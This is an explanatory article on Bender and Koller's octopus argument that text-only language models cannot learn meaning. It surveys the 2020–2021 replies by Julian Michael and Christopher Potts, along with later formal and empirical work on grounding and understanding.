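# Early replies to the octopus argument by Christopher Potts and others, 2020–2021

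## Bender and Koller's claim that text alone cannot teach meaning

The linguists Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, of Saarland University, published the octopus argument in July 2020 in *Climbing towards NLU* ("NLU" is short for natural language understanding). They concluded that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however good its predictions become. The argument is named after their illustration, a story about an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. Several researchers replied over the following year or so. Julian Michael set out the objections that people had raised around the conference where the paper appeared. Christopher Potts of Stanford University argued that nothing in principle rules out understanding in such systems, and Magnus Sahlgren and Fredrik Carlsson argued that neither "meaning" nor "understanding"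 names a single, uniform thing.

Language models estimate what text comes next or fills a gap. By 2020, models such as Google's BERT had overtaken earlier programs on many standard tests, and researchers had begun to write as though the models understood language. Bender's slides for the conference talk quote several examples, including one in which BERT's developers say they wanted "a model that understands sentence relationships". Bender and Koller thought the models were useful but denied that they were close to understanding language as people do.

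In 2018 researchers argued on Twitter about whether a model could learn the meaning of a sentence from raw text alone. Sebastian Ruder took a middle position in the newsletter *Learning Meaning in NLP*, arguing that predicting text gives a model some signal about meaning, but that the model needs further built-in assumptions to learn much of it. Bender and Koller's paper grew out of that exchange. In it, they answered several objections they expected. The paper won the award for best theme paper at ACL 2020, the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

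### Form, intent and convention

Much of the argument rests on definitions. *Form* is any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, the bytes of a text file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. People produce form for a purpose. They want to tell someone something, or have someone open a window, or simply pass the time together. Bender and Koller call this purpose the *communicative intent*, written *i*, and they hold that it always concerns something outside language, even if that something is imaginary. *Meaning* is the relation between form and intent. If E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents, then the meaning relation is a set of pairs:

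M ⊆ E × I

A pair (*e*, *i*) belongs to M if a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. *Understanding* means retrieving *i* from *e* in a given context.

The same expression can serve many intents, so linguists also speak of its *conventional meaning*, written *s*, which is what the expression contributes in every context of use, given the language it belongs to. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs a language's expressions with their conventional meanings. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, illustrate the difference with an example from Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to his coworkers. The word's conventional meaning is just a slab, but the builder's intent is that someone bring him one.

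Bender and Koller don't commit to a particular account of what conventional meanings are. They require only that a conventional meaning have an interpretation, for instance that one can check whether a sentence is true in some state of the world. So C, like M, links expressions to something outside language. In conversation, people use C to arrive at M. A speaker picks an expression whose conventional meaning suits the intent, and the hearer infers the intent from that meaning, the situation and some guesses about the speaker's state of mind. The hearer's inference is important in the octopus story.

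### What text contains and what it leaves out

A large body of text contains expressions without the intents behind them. It also contains *distributional information*, or facts about which words occur near, or in place of, others. The linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth proposed in the 1950s that one can infer a word's meaning from the contexts in which it appears, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe how language models use this idea. A model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called a vector, and estimates which word is likely to come next. Training compares the estimate with the word that actually follows and adjusts the numbers to make that word more probable. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vector for "coconut" should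 be close to the one for "mango".

Bender and Koller think this still leaves out *grounding*, a connection between words and things outside language that people get through perception, action and interaction. They took the idea from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) compared a computer that manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more characters, never to the things they refer to. Harnad was writing about older programs that worked with explicit symbols, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think much the same problem arises for vectors. They also point out that researchers use "grounding" in at least five senses. They consider the central one to be referential grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it refers to.

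### The octopus test

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and start messaging each other with telegraphs they find there, which are linked by an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O cannot visit or see the islands and knows no English at first, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns. In time he can predict how B will respond to what A writes, and he notices that some words occur in similar contexts. Then, out of loneliness, he cuts the cable and answers A himself, posing as B.

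Bender and Koller call the octopus's attempt to pass as B a weak form of the Turing test, Alan Turing's proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if it can pass for human in written conversation. The test is weak because A has no reason to suspect that she is writing to anyone but B. They think whether A notices depends on what she wants to talk about.

O can probably manage small talk. When A mentions a pretty sunset, O sends the kind of reply B used to send. A and B exchange such messages mainly to keep each other company, so a reply needs to be little more than coherent. O can write one even though he does not know what a sunset is.

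Next A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went and how to improve it. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refer to, so he could not build the device even if he had the materials. He relies instead on distributional information. The message resembles earlier ones about, say, mangos and nails, which B often answered with praise, so O tells A that it is a cool idea and congratulates her. A may well be satisfied. If so, Bender and Koller argue, she has supplied all the meaning herself by taking the words in their conventional English meaning, assuming that a person with intentions sent them, and reading an intent into them.

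Finally, an angry bear chases A. She has some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon from them. O now has to connect words with particular objects and what those objects can do, in a situation unlike any in the earlier messages. Bender and Koller say that he fails here. (They also gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a language model of the period.) They concede that the task requires reasoning and inventiveness as well as a grasp of meaning, so failure alone would not show which of these O lacks. That is presumably why they make O hyper-intelligent, because if he still fails, the cause must be what he had to learn from.

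A second example replaces English with the programming language Java. Suppose someone trains a model, of any type and for as long as they like, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub. The model receives the text of the programs without their inputs or outputs, although critics soon pointed out that such code often contains unit tests. The tester then gives the model a program and asks for the result of running it. The University of Washington slides acknowledge the likely objection that this test is unfair and accept it. For Bender and Koller, the test is unfair because the meaning of a Java program is what it makes a machine do, and the training data do not include that.

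### The argument in steps

One can set out the reasoning as five premises.

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language: M pairs expressions with communicative intents, and C pairs them with conventional meanings that have an interpretation.
2. A text-only language model has only form to learn from.
3. Form alone carries too little signal for any learner, however capable, to work out M or C.
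4. Understanding an expression means retrieving the intent behind it, and this requires M.
5. Some tasks that people carry out in language are beyond any system that has not learned M.

Premises 1 to 3 give the main thesis, that a text-only language model cannot learn meaning. Premise 4 adds that it cannot understand language either. Adding premise 5 leads to the prediction that a sufficiently sensitive test of behaviour will expose such a system, as the bear exposes O.

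The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The first two premises do not establish the thesis on their own, because learners sometimes infer things they have never observed. Bender and Koller need the stronger claim that intents cannot be inferred from text alone. Their reason is that a learner has to guess what speakers intend and then test those guesses against the world.

They find some support in how children learn to talk. The slides cite studies in which children did not learn a language from television or radio alone, and others in which children picked up words faster when they and a caregiver were more successful at attending to the same thing. Adults can learn a great deal from books, but on this account that is because they first learned the language with other people. The evidence fits premise 3 but does little to prove it, because findings about what human infants need do not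 show what a different kind of learner could do with vastly more text.

### Thesis, prediction and the Chinese Room

Bender and Koller's main thesis could be true even if their behavioural prediction is false. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, finds the thesis convincing under some mainstream definitions of "meaning", though not all, and notes that by itself it implies nothing about how well a system will do on tasks that take place entirely in language. For example, a translation system might build a rich internal model of the world purely from text and consult it for every sentence. On Bender and Koller's definition, this system would translate without any reference to meaning, but it might still translate very well.

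Bowman also found that later papers often blurred this distinction. One cited the impossibility of learning meaning from form as a reason to adopt a new regularisation technique, a way of constraining a model during training. But if the thesis is true, no such technique can help, because the model is still learning from form alone.

Bender and Koller go further than the thesis, because they also expect O's use of language to eventually diverge from that of someone with real communicative intents. It is hard to say what would refute this, since a system that passes one test might still fail a more sensitive one. But a long enough run of passes would make premise 5 hard to believe, or suggest that the system had learned M.

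This exposure to evidence separates the octopus from its best-known predecessor, the Chinese Room. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of English rules for matching some Chinese symbols with others. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols. The programmers have written the rules so well that his answers are "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the narrow conclusion that running a program may make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding, so the Turing test is inadequate.

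Searle assumes perfect behaviour and denies that it amounts to understanding, so no performance by a machine could count against his argument. Bender and Koller do not make that assumption. Searle's programmers give him a finished rulebook, whereas O has to work out his own rules from overheard messages, and Bender and Koller claim that he cannot work out good enough ones. Searle's argument also covers every computer program, whatever data went into it, while Bender and Koller's is about the data and leaves open that a computer with better data could learn meaning.

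### Which systems the thesis covers

Bender and Koller use "language model" to mean any system trained only to predict strings, whether the units are characters, words or sentences. Their claim depends on the kind of training data, not on the system's design or the quantity of text. They allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data add some form of grounding to the text, to the extent that those data represent communicative intent. They allow something similar for data in which people have marked how pieces of text relate in meaning. Bowman likewise holds that the argument supports no strong prediction about models that learn from images as well as text, or that receive further training to produce labels.

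The restriction to text alone matters more now than it did in 2020. Cheng and Cotterell, who restate the octopus argument in terms of probability, observe that developers no longer train the most capable models only on text. After training a model to predict text, they routinely use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Those judgments carry some information, which raw text lacks, about whether an answer did what the person wanted. Coelho Mollo and Millière go further and argue that such feedback can give a model referential grounding, and that adding images is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On Bender and Koller's terms, whether feedback can teach meaning would depend on how much of a speaker's intent a preference between two answers reveals.

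## Objections at the 2020 conference: how much can be recovered from text

Bender and Koller discussed their paper in two live online sessions on 7 July 2020, and the debate continued on Twitter and in the conference's chat rooms. The chat has since disappeared, but Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, quoted many of the remarks and combined the main objections into a single argument. The critics he quotes doubted premise 3, that form carries too little signal, because they thought a capable learner might recover most of meaning from text and need only a little help with the rest. Few of them thought that text contains everything about meaning.

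### Trials with GPT-2 and GPT-3

In their appendices, Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 text from the bear chase and simple arithmetic problems to continue. GPT-2 mostly produced no coherent advice about bears, and it got the sums wrong or didn't answer them. Bender and Koller took this as a sign that GPT-2 did not know the meaning of its own sentences. They added that simple arithmetic was beyond "any pure LM" (language model).

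The blogger Gwern Branwen then tried several of the same prompts on GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text. GPT-3 answered the arithmetic questions correctly. After Branwen reworked the prompt somewhat, it also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear.

Michael thinks this misses the point, because the octopus scenes illustrate the argument and are not tests of whether a given system understands. Bender and Koller infer O's failure from their thesis rather than using it as proof of the thesis. The bear scene illustrates B's ability to cope with a situation new to both islanders, whereas GPT-3 had almost certainly seen advice on handling wildlife. Michael adds that a model that needs such careful prompting is hardly a helpful conversation partner.

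This defence works better for the bear example than for the arithmetic one. Bender and Koller made a general prediction about arithmetic, and GPT-3, a model trained only on text, proved it wrong. GPT-3 may have been recalling sums it had seen, but Bender and Koller had not made an exception for recall.

Michael also faults the GPT-2 trials because they test a model on something other than its training task. O learns to predict B's replies and is then tested on exactly that. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with an arithmetic question might well continue with another question. Likely text can also be false. Allyson Ettinger had found that when BERT filled the gap in "A robin is not a ...", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". People also tend to write about what is unusual, so "pigs fly" may be more common in text than "pigs walk". Michael points out that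 even an atom-for-atom copy of a person would fail a test of factual accuracy if its job were to predict web text.

A wrong answer may therefore show only that nobody has asked the model properly. Researchers can also put worked examples in the prompt. *GPT 3*, Gwern's page on his experiments, describes teaching the model a task this way. In a test closer to the model's training, GPT-3's developers had it write news articles and asked people to tell these from real ones. People were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Michael considers this test fair but weak, since it involves no conversation and little that is new. He doubts that such results will settle much, since there may always be a more sensitive test, and he asks readers who dismiss the successes to be equally sceptical of GPT-2's failures.

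### Hidden variables and the grounded toehold

The central objection is that a learner may be able to infer meaning from training data that do not contain it. Statistical methods routinely estimate hidden, or latent, variables, which are absent from the data.

Michael's example is the hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states nobody can observe, and each state produces visible signals with certain probabilities. For instance, a diary might record only whether its owner carried an umbrella each day. A learner who assumes two hidden states can estimate from a long enough diary how likely each state is to follow the other, and how likely an umbrella is in each. The learner can't tell from the diary that one of the states is rain, but could find out by looking out of the window once, on a day when the state is not in doubt.

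In the conference chat, Graham Neubig applied the same idea to language. Training on text might produce a structure that matches the structure of meaning except for its labels (an isomorphism). A little grounding would then be enough to attach the right labels. Neubig accepted that text alone is not enough, but found it "a little bit too harsh" to stop at that conclusion. One could measure how much the text had contributed by comparing the bits needed to describe the learned model with the bits needed to describe the relabelling. Michael notes that the learner has a large advantage in the hidden Markov case, because the kind of process that produced the data is given in advance.

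Jesse Dunietz asked how much grounding a learner could derive from a very small "toehold", given huge amounts of text and very clever inference. Bender agreed that a learner could in principle combine a toehold with the patterns in language to get "a long ways", but she did not say that it would get as far as understanding.

Michael's colour example shows how little contact with the world O might need. Suppose O has worked out, from messages alone, where every colour word falls on three scales: light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out. He doesn't know what any of the scales measures. He then follows the cable to the surface, where A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like, along with their opposites. He can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has ever shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

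Some numbers, which are an illustration and not Michael's own, make the division of labour clearer. Say there are 100 colour words. O has three unlabelled scales to match with three visible qualities, which he can do in 3! = 6 ways, and each scale can run in either direction, which gives 2³ = 8 possibilities. So there are

3! × 2³ = 48

ways to attach his scales to the world. Choosing among 48 equally likely options takes log₂ 48 ≈ 5.6 bits of information, so six well-chosen yes-or-no answers would be enough. Without the scales, someone matching 100 words to 100 colours would face 100! possible pairings, which is about 525 bits. On this accounting, O got about 99% of the information from text.

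The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- O knows which words are colour words, and text has placed every one of them accurately on all three scales.
- Three scales are enough to tell the colours apart.
- Once on land, O can see the three qualities and judge them much as A does.
- His scales line up with those qualities. If he had learned only how far apart the words are, he could turn the whole arrangement to any angle, and there would be infinitely many ways to attach it. A handful of named colours would then be needed to fix the angle.

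The objection depends mostly on the first assumption, which grants much of what Bender and Koller dispute. Colour words are also unusually easy to place on a few scales, and nobody has a similarly short list of scales that would place "coconut", "promise" and "because".

Michael concludes that if the assumptions do hold, it is no longer obvious why O would have to fail the octopus test. O takes the test in writing and never has to pick out a lavender object, so the missing 5.6 bits may make no difference to his replies.

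### Matching languages, and matching text to images

Bender and Koller had themselves noted that researchers had begun to build translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. They conceded that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggested, as an alternative, that accurate translation does not require understanding, which is close to Bowman's point about the translation system with a rich internal model.

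*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an early method of this kind, developed by Guillaume Lample and colleagues. They started with word vectors for two languages, learned separately. They adjusted one set until a second program, trained to tell the languages apart, could no longer do so, and then refined the match. For common combinations such as English and Spanish, the resulting word-for-word translations equalled or beat those of methods that learn from translated word pairs. The learner finds the relabelling without being given any matching words. But it connects words only to other words, so a speaker of neither language would still be in the position of Harnad's student with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

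Replacing the second language with images comes closer to grounding. Ramidi and Scharp review studies that compare representations learned separately from text and from pictures. If "cat" is near "dog" and far from "truck" among the word vectors, and pictures of these things are arranged the same way, one can look for the pairing of words and pictures that makes the two patterns of similarity agree. This works only because the patterns are asymmetrical; if colours were arranged with perfect symmetry, all 48 options would fit equally well.

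Schnaus and colleagues matched vision and language models with no paired examples. They got up to 100% of the pairings right in a small trial with ten categories, where they could check every combination. A method designed for larger problems classified 51.1% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, where chance is 10%. Aho and colleagues tested something similar to Dunietz's toehold. Their program had to match two new words with two new images, using concepts for which it already had both a word and an image. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 of these concepts and about 90% with 83, where chance is 50%.

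Ramidi and Scharp think these findings undermine the octopus argument. They suggest that if O had a camera, he could build a representation of what it showed, search for a mapping between that representation and the islanders' words, and eventually produce a picture of a coconut without having seen one. They also warn that some of the similarity may come from the methods used to produce the vectors.

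In each comparison, one model learned from text alone and still acquired a structure that fits the visual world. To that extent, the results bear on text-only models and support Neubig. They don't show that a text-only model can complete the match, because the procedure needs images, which Bender and Koller's O doesn't have.

### Unit tests as a toehold inside the text

The Java example raises the possibility that text itself gives a model some access to meaning. Programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether other code works. A typical line starts with `assertEquals(f(x),` and then gives the value that the function `f` should return for the input `x`. To predict what comes after the comma, a model in effect has to run `f` on `x`.

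Bender and Koller had anticipated the point and accepted that a learner could conceivably pick up the meaning of Java this way. But they argued that its developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret unit tests, which would give it partial grounding as well as form. Michael doubts that the developer has to do this. Assertions are easy to recognise from their spelling, nearly all of them are true in published code, and working out their values is part of predicting the next symbol. Other regularities also help. For instance, programs nearly always use whole numbers within a certain range to look up items in a list, which gives a learner some clues about how arithmetic on those numbers works.

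Matt Richardson suggested in the chat that a learner might also get by with a few general built-in expectations, for example that text tends to follow the order of events. Michael observes that every learning system has some such expectations, so they could be "in the octopus's DNA". If these expectations count as partial grounding, no learner has only form to learn from, and the thesis covers very little.

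Bender and Koller's reply is also hard to reconcile with their own definition of form, since a unit test is part of the text file, just like the code around it. They can still say that unit tests are a special feature of code, and that ordinary writing seldom states a situation and its outcome so clearly.

Michael also argues that programmers may be systematic in choosing which values to test. A model could learn their habits along with the rules of Java and be unable to separate the two, because it can't run experiments. It would then make mistakes on programs unlike those that people usually test.

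### What assertions can and cannot teach

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, turned the dispute over unit tests into a mathematical question. They imagine a learner that can check any number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and always gets the correct answer. Real text offers less. The learner must then produce a representation of each expression, after which it can make no more checks on that expression. It succeeds if these representations are always enough to tell whether two expressions have the same value in a context. This is close to Neubig's idea, since the learner has to recover which expressions share a value but doesn't need to know the values.

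Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 in any formula. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, checks whether each one equals the target expression, and stops at the first that does. That string's position in the order becomes the target expression's representation, so two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value. The search always ends because it reaches the target expression itself if no earlier string matches.

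They also prove that the learner can fail when values depend on context. Their example is a family of small programs, each of which checks whether a visible number *n* is less than a secret number *k*. *k* is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one language it is infinite. Suppose the learner tests *n* = 1, 10 and 1,000, and the check comes out true each time. These results fit both an infinite *k* and *k* = 1,001. In the second case the check is false from *n* = 1,001 onwards, so the learner will be wrong about one of the two languages. More tests don't solve this, because the learner must stop at some point and a larger finite *k* would still fit the results.

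The result applies directly to text-only models, and Merrill and colleagues take it to strengthen Bender and Koller's case. However, it sets a very strict standard, since the learner must be right in every one of infinitely many contexts. A person given only the same answers would also fail. If *n* could not exceed a million, the learner could find what it needed to know about *k* in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, but they expect them to be harder than code, if anything, because words such as pronouns change what they refer to and much depends on circumstances outside the text.

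### How much a single utterance reveals

Merrill and colleagues mainly had conventional meaning in mind. Cheng and Cotterell ask instead how often a listener who has only the utterance can recover what the speaker intended. They split the listener's uncertainty into two parts:

H(intent | utterance) = H(intent | utterance, context) + I(intent; context | utterance)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even when the listener knows the context, which Cheng and Cotterell assume is usually small because people generally understand each other. The second is the information that only the context can supply. If there are N possible intents, the listener's accuracy *p* obeys

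*p* ≤ 1 − [H(intent | utterance) − h(*p*)] / log₂(N − 1)

where h(*p*) is a correction of at most one bit. The more uncertainty the words leave, the lower this ceiling, and no amount of training raises it.

Cheng and Cotterell tested the bound on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun when the situation makes it clear, and a fifth of these lines had a dropped pronoun. The task was to identify which of 12 pronouns the speaker had in mind. The estimated ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule that picks the pronoun if it is present and otherwise guesses "I" scored 85%. Programs using the internal activations of six language models did little better. In a second test, the programs had to recover the colour a speaker was describing, and they again stayed below the ceiling.

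This limit applies to more than text-only models. Three of the six models had also learned from images, and it applied to them because they too received only the utterance. It would apply equally to a person who read one subtitle without seeing the programme. On Bender and Koller's definition, a listener has context to draw on, so one who fails without it may still have learned the language. Cheng and Cotterell also count earlier conversation as context, and O overhears all of that. Their limit therefore applies more to reading isolated sentences than to what a learner could extract from a whole archive of messages.

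### Michael's verdict

Michael sides with the critics on the octopus test. He finds Bender and Koller's thesis narrow and of little practical consequence if it is taken literally, as a claim about what a text-only system could ever write. But he thinks they are right on the broader point that people who build and use these systems need to ask how a model produces its answers and what connects those answers to the world.

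Michael's example is T5, a model that first learned by predicting missing text. Google researchers had shown that, after some further training, it could answer general-knowledge questions surprisingly well. What the model stores could be described as facts, but equally as what encyclopedias report, what people commonly believe or what American schools teach. These mostly agree with one another and with the truth, but not always, and Michael sees no reason to think the truth has special status in the model. Whoever trains it further has to supply the notion of a fact by choosing the examples and deciding which answers count as correct. Michael sees this as another way of making Bender and Koller's point that, if understanding means relating words to what people use them for, predicting text has not provided it.

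## Christopher Potts: no reason in principle to rule understanding out

The critics Michael quotes asked how much a learner could recover from text. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who also works in computer science, asked whether there is any good reason to think that language models can never understand language. He did so in an October 2020 online essay, *Is it possible for language models to achieve language understanding?* He concluded that "we have no reason to think that language models cannot", as quoted in Luohan Academy's 2023 interview with him, *Chris Potts*. This claim is about what is possible, so it could be true even if no model in 2020 understood anything.

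Merrill and colleagues take two further ideas from the essay. Potts, like Michael, pointed to unit tests as a source of information about what code means. He also expected that statements in text would tend to be true. If they do, ordinary sentences can work a little like unit tests. For example, a reader can learn from "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" that two descriptions fit the same animal. Michael's example of flying pigs shows that this tendency is not very reliable.

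The detailed argument comes from later texts, above all one that Potts wrote with five Stanford colleagues in 2021.

### Prediction without a limit on the data

Potts and his colleagues wrote about foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. They took the defining feature of these models to be *self-supervision*, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own data, without labels or rewards from people. Given "The sandwich contains peanut", it learns that "butter" is a likely next word. Potts and his colleagues granted that this does not obviously tell the model anything about what sandwiches are, and Bender and Koller could agree with everything up to this point.

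But self-supervision doesn't restrict what a model learns from. The data could include computer code, images, sound recordings and sensor readings as well as text. A model that only predicts what goes with what might then learn that certain words tend to accompany certain patterns of pixels.

The two groups were partly answering different questions. Bender and Koller asked whether anything can learn meaning from text, while Potts and his colleagues asked whether prediction can lead to understanding when the data can be of any kind.

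### Three views of what understanding is

Potts and his colleagues thought that people often confuse the question of what understanding is with the question of how to find out whether a system has it. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and in their 2021 argument Potts and his colleagues distinguished three broad views. The octopus and the word "coconut" can illustrate all three.

According to *internalism*, understanding language means retrieving the right internal representations in response to it. To understand the word "coconut", O would need a concept of a coconut, connected in the right way to his other concepts, and would have to retrieve it when he encounters the word.

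According to *referentialism*, understanding a sentence means being in a position to know what it would take for the sentence to be true. O would need to know what the island would have to be like for "there is a coconut on the roof" to be true, and be able to judge whether it is true when presented with the situation.

According to *pragmatism*, understanding language means being disposed to use it in the right way. To understand messages about coconuts, O would have to draw sensible conclusions from them and reply appropriately, whatever went on inside him. A pragmatist takes good use of language to be all that understanding requires, not merely a symptom of it.

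Internalism requires a model to learn a mapping from words to concepts, while referentialism requires one from words to things, or from situations to truth and falsity. Potts and his colleagues accepted that a model trained only on text might face a fundamental limit in learning such mappings. They mentioned the proofs by Merrill and colleagues, but thought that these rest on very strong assumptions about what learning a meaning involves. They suggested that a model with more varied data might find good stand-ins for the mapping in patterns of co-occurrence.

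A referentialist could object that a stand-in for a coconut, built out of pixels and sensor readings, is still not a coconut. Potts and his colleagues replied that the same question arises for people. Their reply puts the model and the human speaker in a similar position, but it doesn't explain how either of them refers to anything. They also noted that if the mapping has to include what causes what, correlations in the data may not be enough to learn it.

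### The octopus with pictures

Potts and his colleagues read the octopus story as combining referentialism and pragmatism, since O's inability to refer eventually shows in his replies. They accepted that this is true of the original O, because he lacks information he needs.

Potts and his colleagues replied by supposing that the cable also carries digital images, sound and sensor readings from the islands, and that O can learn which of these go with which words. O would then have seen pictures of coconuts and heard the bear. He might still have too little data to cope with new situations, but they thought this would be a practical problem and perhaps not a limit in principle.

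This does little to answer Bender and Koller's main thesis, which concerns systems that learn from text alone, because the new octopus also learns from other data. Potts and his colleagues themselves said in a footnote that Bender and Koller seem to allow that such data could change the outcome, especially if O could also cooperate with the islanders on something they can all observe. Moore (2022), in *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, reads Bender and Koller similarly.

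The two sides may still disagree about how much the pictures would help. A photograph shows O what a coconut looks like, but not A's communicative intent when she mentions one. That is presumably why the footnote stresses cooperation.

The reply works better against a broader conclusion that readers might draw from the octopus argument, namely that no system that merely predicts its data could understand language. *Understanding Natural Language Understanding Systems. A Critical Analysis* (2023) similarly treats the octopus as a good reason to combine text with other kinds of data, not as a "killing argument" against foundation models. Potts and his colleagues also thought that training on several kinds of data was the most promising route to understanding, but they left open whether self-supervision would then be enough.

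### What is left for a text-only model

If the pictures are taken away again, the answer depends on which view of understanding one holds.

For a pragmatist, a text-only model understands if it uses language well enough, so the only question is whether it can use language that well. Moore accepts that with enough data and computing power, a model could become indistinguishable from a person communicating over a wire, and cites Potts as holding something similar. But Moore doubts that enlarging models is a realistic way to achieve this. An average American child has heard between ten and fifty million words by the age of five, while GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, thousands of times as many. Moore would rather ask how much data a model needs, and of how many kinds, than what it could learn in theory. Moore's doubt doesn't contradict Potts, who made a claim only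 about what is possible.

An internalist asks what structure a model builds from text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. Abdou and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colour words much as people perceive the colours. This gives some support to the assumption behind Michael's colour example, that a model can learn the right places for colour words from text. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid drawn with text characters. GPT-3 could then use other direction words correctly, even after the researchers rotated the grid, but not after they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples, rather like Dunietz's toehold, to apply this.

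Other findings suggest that what models learn from text is patchier than human understanding. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. Newer models that reason step by step do much better, although the likelihood of the answer still affects their performance.

Potts discussed a related case at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in April 2022. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2022) reports that he asked the audience to compare two programs that learn chess. One is trained only on a huge collection of move sequences, without being told the rules, which moves are possible or what counts as success. The other is given the possible moves, studies example games, practises against itself and receives rewards. Potts thought the first program could probably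 learn a great deal, but might also need some minimal reward signal. This is a concession, because a model that needs rewards is no longer purely self-supervised.

Experiments with the board game Othello come close to what Potts imagined. Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves from sequences of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could still work out where the pieces were from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal in the altered position, so it was using the board to choose them.

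Vafa and colleagues found, however, that an Othello model trained on random games passed their tests for a coherent picture of the game, while one trained on human championship games did not. Random play reaches many positions that good players avoid. Human writing is more like the championship games, since people describe only what they find worth describing. The islanders' messages would have the same gaps. For example, nobody had written about fighting off a bear with sticks before the bear appeared.

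For a referentialist, a text-only model is in the weakest position, because even an accurate internal structure might not be connected to anything outside language.

### How anyone could tell

Behavioural tests suit pragmatism best, since on that view understanding consists of good enough behaviour. But Potts and his colleagues noticed that when a program beats estimated human performance on a language test, researchers usually decide that the test was flawed. They suggested that the right test may be hard to design, or that these researchers were internalists or referentialists all along.

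On those two views, a crude system may pass a behavioural test because the test has gaps, and a system that has learned the right mapping may fail because of the question's wording. Potts and his colleagues therefore recommended also studying what happens inside the model.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, object that internalism and referentialism are too vague to apply rigorously, and they defend pragmatism with their own definition. It uses a set of questions on a subject, with each answer scored from 0 to 1. A system understands the subject if its average score is high enough, for example at least 0.7, and it almost never gives a ridiculous answer, for example to fewer than one question in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the rate of ridiculous answers is below one in 1,000, a tester would have to ask about 3,000 randomly chosen questions without getting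 a single one.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that the models of 2024 understood only the simplest subjects. They also describe Potts and his colleagues as opponents of pragmatism, which is a little unfair. In 2021, Potts and his colleagues pointed out weaknesses in existing tests, but they didn't choose between the three views.

In his Santa Fe talk, Potts described a method for examining a model's internal activity. He and his collaborators identified activity that went with particular features of the input, then tested whether the pieces of activity affected one another in the same way as the features did. The causal relations matched in several important cases, including in BERT. Similar research suggested that large language models also track which concepts entail others.

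The philosopher Lisa Miracchi doubted that one can make sense of a network's activity without considering how the network interacts with its surroundings. Millhouse and colleagues illustrate part of the difficulty with two imaginary species of frog. Both have similar nerve circuits that send similar signals, but one species uses them to detect flies and the other to detect ants. Examining the circuits alone would not reveal that the signal means "fly" in one species and "ant" in the other.

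Potts asked what a model would still lack if it had rich data of many kinds. Miracchi answered that perception is often a continuous loop in which an animal acts, perceives the result and acts again. An octopus with a camera feed would only be watching, so the objection applies to it as well as to the original octopus. The objection also fits Bender and Koller's view that a learner has to test guesses against the world. Potts had suggested to another questioner that a model might learn actively by talking to people and observing how they respond. O can do this too once he has cut the cable, but he gets only text back.

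By 2023 Potts was more confident. He told Luohan Academy that models seemed to be learning a mapping from words to human concepts and were "on the road to true understanding". That is progress by internalist standards, though a referentialist could still ask how the concepts connect to things. The models he had discussed in 2021 and 2022 were purely self-supervised, but he said the best models now learned from human feedback, which took them "way beyond self-supervision". He did not think understanding would make models trustworthy, since people understand language and are not always trustworthy.

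### Reference through a speech community

The octopus with pictures gets his connection to coconuts by observing them. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something even if its user has never had contact with it. This argument does not come from Potts, whose essay they cite only on a side issue, models' ability to learn how words relate to one another.

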